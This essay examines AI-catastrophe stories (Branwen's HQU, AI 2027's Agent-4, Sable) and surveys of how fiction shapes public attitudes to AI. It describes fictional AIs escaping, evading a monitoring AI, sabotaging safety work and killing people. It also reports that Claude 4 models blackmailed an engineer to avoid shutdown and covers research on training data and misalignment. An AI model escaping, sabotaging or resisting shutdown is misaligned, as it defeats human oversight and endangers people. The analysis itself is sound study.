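Yudkowsky and Soares put a three-chapter story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their case against building superintelligence. The story follows an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it, finds human helpers and spreads a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors then give AI more and more computing power in the hope of a cure. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the ending but not the route, just as you can predict that a grandmaster will beat you without knowing the moves. This means that a silly step in the plot, or any other fault in the story, can't count against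 their argument, so readers have to judge the case on the other chapters.

### A story with links

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) begins with a researcher who starts an experiment and goes out for the night. The program, HQU, searches for better learning systems by trying them on many tasks and keeping those that earn the most reward. While the researcher is out, it becomes able to think of itself as an agent in the world.

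HQU's training text includes a description of an evil AI named Clippy, which behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. HQU predicts text by role-playing the people and characters in it, and it notices that its situation matches Clippy's. It puts the chance that it is Clippy at one in 100,000. But a Clippy that seized the computers could set its own reward as high as it liked. If that reward is more than 100,000 times the ordinary one, acting like Clippy has the higher expected value, much as in Pascal's wager. HQU starts to choose slightly more Clippy-like actions, takes them as evidence that it is Clippy, and so raises its estimate of the probability.

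HQU breaks out through a badly written web form, steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and uses a flaw in Linux to spread to about a billion devices. A government AI called LevAIthan, which people check at every step, raises the alarm. Its overseers suspect a false alarm and run LevAIthan again, but HQU's copies destroy it before they finish. Branwen also mocks the reply that a machine only "fake-plans" and "fake-thinks", adding "The deaths, however, are real."

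Readers first see the story as plain text, and links to research appear when they reach the end. Someone who mistook a step in the plot for made-up jargon can then look up the research behind it. But each link can only show that one step is possible. The plot also needs a lucky improvement, a night when nobody is watching and a program with live internet access, all in the same run.

### A story with dates

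In April 2025, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how superintelligence might arrive. Its five authors were led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more fun to read. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that version away and wrote another. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis.

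An invented company, OpenBrain, uses each AI to speed up research on the next. AI 2027 expresses the speed-up as a multiplier, so a multiplier of 1.5 means a week's research yields what would have taken a week and a half without AI. China steals the second model in February 2027. By September, the fourth model, Agent-4, has a multiplier of about 50, which is nearly a year of progress every week.

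In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives its models a sensible written list of rules, but training mostly rewards success at hard tasks and can check honesty only in a few areas. Agent-4 therefore ends up with the goals that helped it score well. This is inner misalignment, the lesson that Yudkowsky says the paperclip factory story lost. *AI 2027* compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who puts up with regulations while hoping someone will cut the red tape, and warns that the comparison treats the model as a person. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain trusts it and will let it design its successor.

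The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging its work, and someone leaks the team's memo to the press. A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and by 2030 AIs run the economy and kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee switches to a safer kind of AI, and people stay in control.

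| | Branwen's story | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|
| What does it want, and how did it come to want it? | The highest reward, because training selected for it; a story gives it the idea of seizing the computers that keep score | To go on doing AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, because these habits helped it succeed in training |
| Why does it harm people? | They could damage or switch off its computers | It cares about their preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects, and it no longer needs their labour |
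| Why can nobody stop it? | It has a billion devices before most people know it exists | It is useful, it runs the company's security, and each country fears the other |
| What would have prevented the harm? | Somebody watching the run, and no live internet access | Shutting down Agent-4 when the safety team asked |

Neither machine hates anyone. In both stories, the fourth answer is an ordinary precaution that someone skips for an ordinary reason. The researcher wants to go out, and the committee fears losing its lead.

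### Five steps at 70 per cent

Suppose that a story has five steps, and that each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about 17 per cent, and a sixth step would bring it down to 12. Readers tend to feel the opposite, because each detail makes the story easier to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations, and gave the higher estimate. That can't be right, because every case in which both things happen is also a case in which relations break down.

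Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, that the team gave the particular goals they wrote for Agent-4 a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He also thinks it less likely than not that a misaligned AI would kill everybody, since keeping people alive would require so little of it. A reader who remembers only that everyone dies in 2030 therefore remembers a step that Lifland doubts.

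A danger can be more likely than a story that has a 17 per cent chance of coming true, if other routes lead to the same outcome. Lifland holds that people have lost once misaligned AIs are running everything, and that the biological weapon in the race ending is only one way the AIs could then kill them. This is reasonable, but readers need an argument that the other routes exist, and a single story can't supply one.

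Nor can a writer avoid the problem by choosing the likeliest event at every step. Lifland imagines that each month has a 3 per cent chance of something very strange. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will produce a future in which nothing strange ever happens. Yet over five years the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.84

or 84 per cent. Lifland now thinks that the team probably left out too many strange events, although each one would have given critics something to attack.

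Detail also limits the audience. The first few paragraphs of Branwen's story mention evolutionary search, batch sizes and backpropagation, which will put off most people who enjoyed *The Terminator*. *AI 2027* did much better than its team expected and reached some officials. The team had also offered prizes for rival scenarios, which would have helped readers see *AI 2027* as one path among many, but Lifland found the entries less exciting than the team had hoped.

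### The quarrel over the date

*AI 2027* is named for the single year its authors thought most likely, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were later. The most likely year can come before the median when a little probability is spread over each of many later years. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was 2028. Lifland's median for an earlier step, AI that outdoes the best human programmers, was 2030. Many readers took the title as the prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added a correction to the page.

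The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a blogger called titotal, who examined the model behind the date. It started from METR's measure of how long a coding task AIs can finish, which had recently been doubling about every four months. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes *D* months, then all the doublings that could ever happen take

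*D* + 0.9*D* + 0.81*D* + … = *D* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10*D*

With a first doubling of four months, AIs could finish tasks of any length after 40 months, whether they started with tasks of an hour or a second. The objection is that a forecast based on measurements should depend on what people measured.

Lifland accepted several of titotal's points, and the team changed the model, which moved its median back by a year and a half. He rejected the broader complaint that exercises like this have little value. The team later replaced the graph on the page because its curve did not come from the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) themselves called the reliance on task length a huge weakness, since nobody knows what length would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would.

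Other critics objected to the plot. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, where Soares works, praises the scenario but finds only the race ending realistic, because the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland partly agrees. The team tried to write a good ending that would still work if solving alignment took longer than a few months, but found nothing that seemed realistic. In the published version, the company can't be sure that its new methods work and turns out to be lucky. This is better than a magic fix because the team admits the luck. The same team's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) drops another convenient assumption, that one American company will be well ahead of the rest, and gives OpenBrain two rivals a month behind.

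The forecast moved later and then earlier again. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, and later raised this to 75. By August, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The team also considered one section more of a miss. In that section, China's leaders merge the country's AI companies into a single effort in mid-2026.

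Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. They all now expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

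METR's estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and a forecast that has moved by years in both directions could move again. But people who dismissed *AI 2027* because they thought its date was absurdly early were wrong to do so. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, had underestimated AI more than the experts had. A good guess about speed doesn't confirm the rest of the plot, which needs separate evidence about what AIs will want and what governments will do.

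### Experts without a plot

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, uses interviews rather than a scenario. Roher is about to become a father and asks people who work on AI what kind of world his child will live in. He talks to Yudkowsky and other pessimists, then to optimists, and finally to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some reviewers thought he was too easy on the executives.

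Interviews avoid the conjunction problem because nobody has to commit to a sequence of events, and no screenwriter has to give the machine a face. But an expert who speaks for half a minute can state a conclusion and seldom has time to explain the reasoning behind it. Viewers are then likely to judge experts by how calm or sincere they seem, and company heads are practiced at seeming both. The film's one story is about Roher's fear and hope, which may move viewers but doesn't help them decide which expert is right.

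### Stories in the training data

HQU gets its worst idea from a story about a treacherous AI, and developers have begun to ask whether something milder happens to real models, which learn from text that includes a great deal of science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They gave each version thousands of dilemmas with one good and one bad option, some based on *AI 2027*. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI cut this to 31 per cent, adding invented documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51, and adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9. On questions that the invented documents didn't cover, the bad examples made no difference, while the good ones still helped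 a great deal. The good examples also kept most of their effect after the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and after that training the model with the bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models, in fictional workplace scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that safety training had covered conversations but not situations like this, so the model fell back on what its earlier training data suggested an AI would do. They suspect science fiction in particular. When they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on new stories about AIs that behave well, the blackmail rate fell from 65 per cent to 19. The results show that stories about well-behaved AIs can improve a model, but not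 that stories about badly behaved ones caused the blackmail. The study by Tice and colleagues can't settle that either, because their filter removed news and research about AI along with the fiction. A clearer test would remove only the novels, scripts and plot summaries.

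## What surveys and experiments find about viewers' attitudes

Researchers who study viewers can't control which stories about AI people grow up with, so they can't measure the stories' effects as directly as developers can by training a language model several times on different texts. Instead, they ask people what they watch and what they think, or show them a film, a picture or a list of titles and then ask questions. Most of the effects they have found are small. The clearest gap, between science fiction fans and everyone else, mostly disappears when researchers compare people who are alike in other ways.

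### Three ways a film could change minds

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to recurring media portrayals shapes what people believe about the world. If the theory is right, heavy viewers should come to see AI as it is portrayed on screen, while one more film should make little difference. It is less clear whether AI films should make people more or less afraid of AI. In the largest count, about half of film AIs are villains, but the most common lesson on Noessel's list was that AI will be a useful servant. Predicting that films make viewers afraid therefore requires assuming that villains like Skynet influence them more than helpful robots do.

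Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Psychologists think it makes a story's message more persuasive, partly because absorbed viewers are too caught up in the plot to argue with it. If they are right, one good film could be enough to move viewers towards its message, and the most absorbed viewers should move furthest.

Priming means bringing something to mind just before a question to see whether the answer changes. A prime makes an existing idea easier to recall without teaching anything new, so any effect should appear at once, fade quickly and depend on what the person already remembers. Priming is also easy to test, since researchers need only change the order of their questions.

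### Reminders of killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of scaring the public with ideas from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation in a 2018 paper, which they summarise on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which titles they had seen from a list of popular films and series, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample got the list before answering questions about autonomous weapons, and the other half got it afterwards. The survey also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

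Neither the list nor the label made a significant difference across the whole sample. Carpenter had reached the same conclusion about the label in earlier work, and argued that campaigners pass on a fear the public already has.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than others did. The most avid fans opposed them more strongly still when they saw the list first, plausibly because it reminded them of more films and shows. Young and Carpenter call the result a strong effect among fans, but only part of it came from the experiment. Because they chose at random who saw the list first, the list may well have swayed the fans, although a result that appears in only a small part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke. They did not randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched, so the fans may have had other reasons to oppose such weapons.

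The result for everybody else needs care too. Suppose that half of all people oppose autonomous weapons. Two groups of 500 could then differ by chance by as much as

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 500 + 0.25 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.06

or 6 percentage points, so the survey would probably have missed a real difference of 2 or 3. The reminder may also have done nothing because people didn't need one. Most Americans know what a Terminator is, and a question about autonomous weapons may bring it to mind without help. The experiment is decent evidence that a reminder doesn't sway most people, but weak evidence about what decades of such films had already done to them.

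Young and Carpenter also looked at the reasons people gave in their own words. Few people mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. This is only modest evidence against the idea that films created the fear, because people don't always know where their fears come from.

Pictures from films don't change attitudes much by themselves either. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in a national online survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read a hopeful sentence about safer and better lives, some read a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and some read both. Some people then saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, some saw a pair of friendly real robots, and some saw a Terminator,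 Skynet's logo and Ultron. The rest saw no picture. Everyone then answered three questions, about developing AI, paying for research on it with public money and banning it. Each person's score was the average of their answers, from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

The pictures of film villains made no significant difference by themselves. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the warning, and neither differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no extra sentence. Support varied more when pictures and sentences were combined. It was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains and read the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants and read the hopeful sentence. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people couldn't tell from a picture alone what they were supposed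 to conclude about AI.

The gap of about half a point is less impressive than it looks, because it compares the two most extreme of sixteen groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would usually have left about 0.3 points between the highest and the lowest, even if all sixteen had held the same views. A photograph of Ultron also gives viewers very little fiction and no story to get absorbed in. Whole news articles about the risks of AI have since moved opinion further than this one sentence did, but articles can state outright what films usually have to imply.

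### Why fans approve of AI

In the same survey, 67 per cent of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more development of AI, against 55 per cent of people who didn't watch science fiction, according to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020). Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this "particularly fascinating" because films so often show AI in a bad light. If portrayals like Skynet frightened viewers, frequent viewers should be less keen on AI than non-viewers.

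People who already like new technology are more likely to choose science fiction. This self-selection can produce the whole gap in attitudes between viewers and non-viewers, even if no film changes anybody's mind.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 440 are technology enthusiasts and 560 are not. Three quarters of the enthusiasts and half of the others want more AI, whatever they watch. Because the enthusiasts watch more science fiction, a survey of this group would find more support for AI among people who watch more of it, even though watching it changed no one's mind.

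| | Frequent viewers | Non-viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 340, of whom 255 want more AI (75%) | 100, of whom 75 want more AI (75%) |
| Others | 160, of whom 80 want more AI (50%) | 400, of whom 200 want more AI (50%) |
| Everyone | 500, of whom 335 want more AI (67%) | 500, of whom 275 want more AI (55%) |

The percentages in the bottom row match those in the real survey. In the other two rows, equal shares of viewers and non-viewers want more AI.

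The same bottom row could appear even if films had reduced support. If films frightened people, and years of viewing had lowered support among frequent viewers from 77 to 67 per cent, those viewers would still be 12 points ahead of everybody else. The raw gap is therefore compatible with films that improve AI's reputation, damage it or leave it unchanged.

Another result from the survey supports self-selection. Among people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, 63 per cent wanted more AI, compared with 51 per cent of people who didn't, which is also a gap of 12 points. A general liking for new technology would produce both gaps.

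Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used the same survey and controlled for age, sex, race, education, income, religion and politics, as well as how much people deferred to scientists, relied on technology, followed news about it and talked about it. Each step up in science fiction viewing was then associated with only 0.04 more points of support on the scale from 0 to 4. The difference between people who hardly ever watched and people who watched nearly every day was about 0.12 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

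They also interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in the autumn of 2020. Science fiction viewers' opinions of AI had not shifted significantly relative to other people's. This is better evidence than a single survey because it accounts for each person's initial opinion. But six months is short compared with a lifetime of films, and somebody who saw *The Terminator* as a teenager has probably already changed as much as the film will change them. The adjustments could also remove a real effect, for instance if science fiction leads people to follow technology news, which then makes them more hopeful.

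Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with technology news and conversation. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the researchers' model predicted support of 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who ignored such news, the two groups hardly differed. Conversation was linked to lower support among fans. Those who regularly discussed technology with family, friends or colleagues had a predicted score of 1.77, against 2.65 for those who never did.

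Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly hopeful in 2020, helped fans see the menacing machines as far-fetched, and that the frightening films gave people more to talk about. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody recorded the conversations. The figures also describe people at the ends of the scales, where there were few respondents. Together, the combinations explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's later attitudes.

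The survey also asked people what first came to mind about AI, and about 11 per cent mentioned fiction. *The Terminator* or Skynet came up 35 times in 1,936 answers, and HAL or *2001* ten times. A few people named friendly machines such as Data. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention a fictional AI, but people who did were no more hostile to AI than people who didn't. Films can therefore shape how people picture AI without determining whether they support it.

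Self-selection also complicates the survey evidence about absorption. Americans who say they get absorbed in science fiction are more in favor of making other planets habitable, even after accounting for how much they watch. But people who already want to live on Mars are likely to get absorbed in films about it.

### Finding the films realistic

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States, matched to the census for age, education and gender. When asked where they got information about AI, 560 people named entertainment and 572 named the news. From a list of things AI can do, 624 people chose replacing human jobs and 228 chose taking over the world. Those who got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to choose taking over the world.

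Nader and colleagues found that people who thought entertainment showed AI realistically were "1.3 times more likely to believe that AI can take over the world". Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24 per cent) ticked that belief, compared with 33 of the 175 (19 per cent) who found them unrealistic. They report the difference as highly significant (*p* = 0.005), but a standard test on these four counts alone gives a *p* of about 0.19, which means that if there were no real link, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. Their test probably also included the many people who had no opinion about realism. The link is weak evidence that believing the films makes people fear a takeover.

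Belief in the films went much more clearly with hope. Leaving out people who were neutral, 300 of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about the future of AI and 62 were pessimistic. Among those who found them unrealistic, the figures were 77 and 44. Nader and colleagues describe the first group as 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic, but that figure is a ratio of odds:

(300 ÷ 62) ÷ (77 ÷ 44) ≈ 2.8

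In the first group, 83 per cent were optimistic, compared with 64 per cent in the second. That gap is still large, though it sounds smaller than 2.8 times.

The influence could run the other way, since people who already expect great things from AI will find clever film robots more believable. People also had different films and series in mind. About 57 per cent called the AI in *Black Mirror* realistic, but only 35 per cent said so of the *Terminator* films. Viewers didn't all take the same message from the *Terminator* films either. Sixteen per cent described their portrayal of AI as positive, perhaps because they remembered the heroic machine in the second one.

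In the focus groups that helped shape the questionnaire, one participant dismissed the doomsday scenarios in films and described a machine, brilliant in one way and stupid in another, that destroys the world while trying "to optimize some product". Tick-box questions could not have captured this answer, which closely resembles the paperclip maximizer.

### Watching a whole film

Researchers can rule out self-selection only by deciding who watches what. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films of about the same length and rating. *Robot and Frank* (2012), which 29 students watched, is about an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory and the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. All the students filled in a questionnaire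 straight afterwards and another online about two weeks later.

The students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots could do for old people. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored one point higher than the others, and they were still 0.97 ahead after two weeks. This is the most lasting effect of a film in any of these studies. It is unsurprising, because some of the questions were about which chores a care robot could do, and the students had just watched a robot do chores in a 90-minute film.

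They were not significantly more willing to use such a robot. They scored 0.16 higher at first and 0.12 higher two weeks later, and the true difference right after the film could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and +0.7. A common rule of thumb is that, to have a good chance of detecting an effect, each group needs about

16 ÷ *d*²

people, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. With 28 people in each group, *d* has to be about 0.75, which is a very large effect for a single film. The experiment couldn't have picked up a modest change in attitudes.

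Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect path. The film gave students a clearer idea of robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots suited their own principles better, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the first link is an experimental result. The other two are correlations between the students' answers on one questionnaire, and a student who already liked robots would have answered all those questions favourably. If the path is real, the film must also have made students less willing in some other way, because overall willingness hardly changed. The researchers suggest that understanding robots better may put some people off.

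The experiment gives little support to narrative transportation as an explanation. Students found the two films equally absorbing (5.18 and 5.21 on a scale from 1 to 7), and those who felt more absorbed in the robot film did not respond to it differently. The theory could still be right, because it predicts that viewers move towards a film's message, and the message of *Robot and Frank* is hard to identify. The robot helps the old thief with burglaries because planning them keeps his mind active. This might be seen as a mild case of outer misalignment, but the questions were about caring for old people, so the experiment did not show whether the students noticed it.

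Dorfling (2020), in *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at the University of South Africa, found that people's attitudes shifted immediately after they watched *I, Robot* or *Chappie*, but that the effect was short-lived. The films had little impact on what people feared or expected from AI. Viewers used them mainly to picture ideas they had come across elsewhere. This fits the American survey, in which people who thought of a film first were no more hostile to AI than other respondents. It also fits Appel's study, in which students kept their clearer idea of robots for two weeks but did not become keener on them.

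### Why the results seem to conflict

Science fiction fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, but also more enthusiastic about AI in general. These results are compatible, because someone can want more AI research and still refuse to let a machine decide whom to kill. Films and television encourage this distinction. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet causes a catastrophe after the military puts it in charge of the missiles, while Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* is a loyal and likeable officer. The students who watched *Robot and Frank* answered questions about a third subject, a machine that helps an old man at home.

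The studies also measured viewing in different ways. Young and Carpenter counted how many titles people had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. The Delaware team asked how often people watched any science fiction, so someone who watched only *Star Trek*, every night, would be a heavy viewer in their survey but a light one in Young and Carpenter's. Nader and colleagues asked where people got their information, and the answers depend on what each person considers information.

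The picture experiment, the 12-point gap and the analysis that reduced that gap also come from the same March 2020 survey, so they are not independent results. If the sample was unusual, all three would be affected.

Nearly all the data are from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2020, only 27 per cent of Americans said they had heard a lot about AI, and 13 per cent had heard nothing. When Nader and colleagues asked for one word to describe it, 37 per cent chose something like "robot" or "android". *What does the public think about AI*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists the term's shifting meaning among the main difficulties in studying public opinion. A survey today would reach many people who have talked to a chatbot. They may rely less on films for their ideas about AI, but a machine that can hold a conversation also makes HAL look less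 far-fetched. Researchers would need new data to know which effect is stronger.

Asking people directly can't settle whether science fiction has influenced their views of AI. Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, put that question to 121 people in early 2023. Only eight said it had not, and 16 said it had influenced them extremely. The researchers recruited people through online forums, including some about science fiction and AI, and then through their own contacts, and 41 of the respondents had doctorates. Even with a perfect sample, people can't know what they would have thought if they had never seen the films. Their answers also depend on how the question is asked. Young and Carpenter's respondents seldom mentioned science fiction when they explained their views unprompted, while almost everybody Santos and colleagues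 asked about its influence said it had affected them.

### An experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have shown people a story about AI and then asked how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The nearest result is the answer that Nader's respondents selected, which was about what AI can do rather than what it is likely to do. Researchers have therefore barely begun to test critics' claim that *The Terminator* has made the public fear the wrong risks from AI or laugh at the ones it should fear.

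A good test would show two groups the same film with one difference in the plot. The machine would kill people because it resents them in one version and because they are in its way in the other. A third group would see a film without any AI. The researchers would ask all three groups how likely a catastrophe is, why a machine might cause one and what would prevent it, and ask again several months later. If the critics of villain framing are right, people who saw the resentful machine should worry less about a real system that seems polite and helpful than people who saw the other version.

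Such a test would need to be large. In Bingaman's experiment, the effects of the hopeful sentence and the warning differed by 0.17 standard deviations. If the effects of the two versions of the story differed by that much, the rule of thumb gives 16 ÷ 0.17², or about 550 people in each group and more than 1,600 in all. That is nearly thirty times the 56 students whose answers Appel and colleagues analysed, and those students each gave about two hours. A short written story would be much cheaper to test than a film, though it might be less absorbing.

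## What people take from the stories

Researchers who study viewers have mostly asked whether they are for or against AI. The answers reveal little about what people think could go wrong or how seriously they take those risks. For example, someone may picture the Terminator whenever AI comes up and still expect nothing worse from it than job losses.

### Sixty students in Budapest

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) separates what people can imagine from what they expect. The research team interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied a technical subject or worked in IT. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, and the other half in 2024–25. They asked each student to describe a very bad future and a very good one involving robots and AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student thought would really happen.

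The students found it easy to describe bad futures. One described people fleeing through flames in a civil war against robots, then a robot dictatorship with the survivors living in small communities. He supposed that this came from a film, but couldn't remember which. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand, including one whose whole answer was "Like the Matrix!"

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked, although only 15 said they liked it. Some knew the plots from friends or internet jokes. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Eight thought science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it. This is a problem for studies that look for the influence of films by comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch none, because the second group may know the stories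 just as well.

More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about than the good one. One explained that a world where everyone is happy offers less drama. For the good future, students hoped for better healthcare or safer countries but said little about how these would come about. Their most common theme was convenience, with robots doing the cooking and cleaning, and one student extended what robot vacuum cleaners already do. Only a few mentioned a film, such as *Star Wars* or *Her*.

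People can picture and narrate a bad future with AI much more easily than a good one, which Vicsek and Pinter call the "AI futures imagination gap". They attribute the gap to a culture that supplies plots for the bad futures. They worry about the political effect, since people who can't picture a future they want can only say what they want to prevent. They suggest backcasting as one remedy, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

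The interviews are good evidence that these students have the gap, but weaker evidence of its cause. Hopeful stories about AI are scarce on screen, especially stories about institutions that work. But on any subject, a disaster is also easier to narrate than a gradual improvement, and people might show the same gap if asked about their home town. The question about the bad future also mentioned robots, which invites answers drawn from robot films.

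### Discounting the films

Few of the students treated the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others believed films take something true and exaggerate it, so milder versions of the same problems could happen. They tended to think the worst futures were 100 or 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more hopeful about AI.

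Allowing for exaggeration makes sense if a film is right about the kind of danger and wrong only about its size. A student who tones down *The Terminator* still imagines hostile robots, just fewer or weaker ones. Toning down the film doesn't lead to the idea of the paperclip maximizer, which is dangerous without being hostile.

Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. Placing the threat two centuries away also gives people little reason to act now.

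The students in the second round relied less on films. In 2021–22 many had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI. By 2024–25 many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier students had often assumed that a machine couldn't be truly creative, but almost none of the later ones did. Some students thought that fluent chatbots made the films look more plausible, while others thought that using a chatbot showed how much the films exaggerate.

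The two rounds involved different students, and three years of news separated them, so chatbots may not explain the whole change. The sample is also small, and the students are young, educated and urban. Hungarians mostly watch Hollywood science fiction, and none of the students mentioned a Hungarian work, so the pattern is more likely to extend to other countries. But the interviews can't show how common it is anywhere.

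### The same pictures in larger surveys

*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI judged eight statements about what it might do, four of them hopes and four of them fears.

| AI might... | Had heard this | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
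| Make us rely on machines too much and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55 | 51 | 8 | 35 |
| Make daily life easier | 53 | 13 | 29 | 48 |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44 | 45 | 7 | 30 |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30 | 34 | 17 | 42 |
| Suit us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20 | 51 | 8 | 18 |
| Let us live forever | 19 | 21 | 25 | 19 |
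| Become the perfect friend | 16 | 30 | 11 | 18 |
| Make our bodies more machine than human | 13 | 38 | 8 | 12 |

Cave and colleagues call the third statement "Uprising". Nearly a third of people thought it likely, far more than the one or two Budapest students who found the films plausible as they stood. The wording probably explains much of the difference. The statement doesn't mention war, robots or hostility, and a person could agree with it because computers already beat people at chess. It describes Skynet and the paperclip maximizer equally well, so the answers don't show which of them, if either, people had in mind.

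More people were concerned about being replaced, or about coming to prefer machines to each other, than about more powerful computers. They also distrusted some of the hopes. The perfect friend, for example, worried almost three times as many people as it excited.

Before judging the statements, 622 people explained what AI is, as they would to a friend. A quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people, about 2 per cent, mentioned fiction, compared with 50 of the 60 students in Budapest. Six of the 14 named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title contains the phrase they had been asked to explain. The gap probably has more to do with the questions than with the two countries, because people need a story to imagine a terrible future but not to define AI.

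*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, who were asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. A third of Canadians gave a worried answer, compared with 9 per cent of Indians. Across all the countries, 40 per cent said they learned about AI from films or television shows, and 13 per cent from using products that contain it. The team counted "AI takes over" as worrying but "Skynet or Terminator" only as futuristic, so somebody who wrote just "Terminator" was not recorded as worried. This was reasonable, since the Budapest students often named the film without expecting its plot to happen.

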